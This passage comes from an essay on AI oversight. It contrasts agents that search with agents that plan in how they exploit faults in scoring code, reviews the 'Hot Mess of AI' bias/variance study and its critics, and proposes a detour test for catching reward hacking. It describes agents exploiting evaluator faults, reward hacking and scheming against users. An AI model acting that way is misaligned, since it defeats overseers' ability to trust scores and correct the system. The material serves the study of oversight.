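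Part of this gap comes from the comparison, since a human paper needed to cite only one of the five to count, while the agents received all five together. The distance also depended on the framework. It was 0.382 with Agent Laboratory, in which several agents discuss each proposal, and 0.265 with a single prompt. An agent may therefore stay close to its sources because of how people set it up. But if it has always stayed close to them, its record contains little evidence about how it would work away from them.

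### Accidental and deliberate exploitation of a flaw

Whether an agent searches or plans also affects what kind of harm an overseer should expect. A search can find a flaw in an evaluator without understanding it. If one candidate in 10,000 gets a high score through a fault in the scoring code, a search of 100 candidates has a 1% chance of trying one, and a search of 100,000 is practically certain to. The search will then keep that candidate because it looks like the best. Greater computing power, which Sutton argues favours search, makes such accidents more likely.

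A planner can foresee that a change would exploit the fault, and either avoid that change or make it without trying others first. A low number of attempts therefore doesn't show that the planner is honest. If the planner's goal is the high score itself, it may respond to a repair by looking for another fault, as an animal with a map takes a detour. The skill that makes a planner useful on a new task would also help it pursue the wrong goal there.

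How much of each kind of harm to expect is a matter of dispute. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that many fears about advanced AI assume it will pursue one goal with great consistency, whereas people, though apparently the cleverest creatures on Earth, are often a "hot mess" of conflicting aims. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

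$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is the part of a model's error that recurs on every attempt, as it would if the model consistently pursued the wrong goal, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. The models tested date from 2025 and include Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about safety.

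Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of the models' errors the longer the models reasoned or acted. This was also true when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. In larger models, variance made up a smaller share of errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share stayed the same or rose. The researchers concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

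Hägele and colleagues made one important exception. If people train a model towards a badly chosen objective, the resulting error is systematic and may come to dominate as models get better at what they are trained to do. This is why they think researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the people who set the task didn't intend.

Critics replied that measuring incoherence as a share of the error can be misleading. RobertM's post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The measure would class this model as highly incoherent, although it is rarely wrong. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and another defended the result about long tasks as extremely robust. The second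 also argued that scheming against users would show up as bias, because the model would keep producing the same unwanted outcome.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions even the result about long reasoning. A long chain of plausible steps can often justify more of the possible answers than a short one, so the greater variety of answers may come from the questions rather than the models.

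The most damaging reply concerns the measure itself. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, showed that for multiple-choice questions it is roughly

$$\frac{1-p_m}{1-p_g}$$

where $p_m$ is the share of attempts that gave the model's most common answer and $p_g$ the share that gave the correct one. A model that is right eight times out of nine has $p_m = p_g$, so it scores 1, the maximum. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and is right once scores 0.125. The measure can therefore rise simply because a model becomes more accurate. When Graham and colleagues applied four other measures of inconsistency to the hardest questions, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three families.

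This removes most of the support for the idea that larger models become less consistent on hard questions. It weakens the finding about long reasoning less, because the measure rose on the questions that took the models longer, even though their lower accuracy on those questions should have reduced it.

An overseer can't reliably tell planning from search by whether an agent's errors are systematic or scattered. If the evaluator has a fault that A's grid can reach, A will submit the same faulty file every time, so its errors will be pure bias even though it has no plan. A planner might exploit a different fault on each run, producing different files but the same outcome. Its errors would count as variance if the overseer compared the files, and as bias if the overseer compared the outcomes.

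A detour test is more informative. Suppose an agent got its high score by exploiting a fault in the scoring code. The overseer repairs that fault, leaves another that the agent could find by reading the code, and allows only three runs on a copy of the system with no outside access. A blind search would almost certainly miss the second fault in so few runs. An agent that found it by reading the code and used it, despite clear instructions against such shortcuts, would be competently pursuing a wrong goal.
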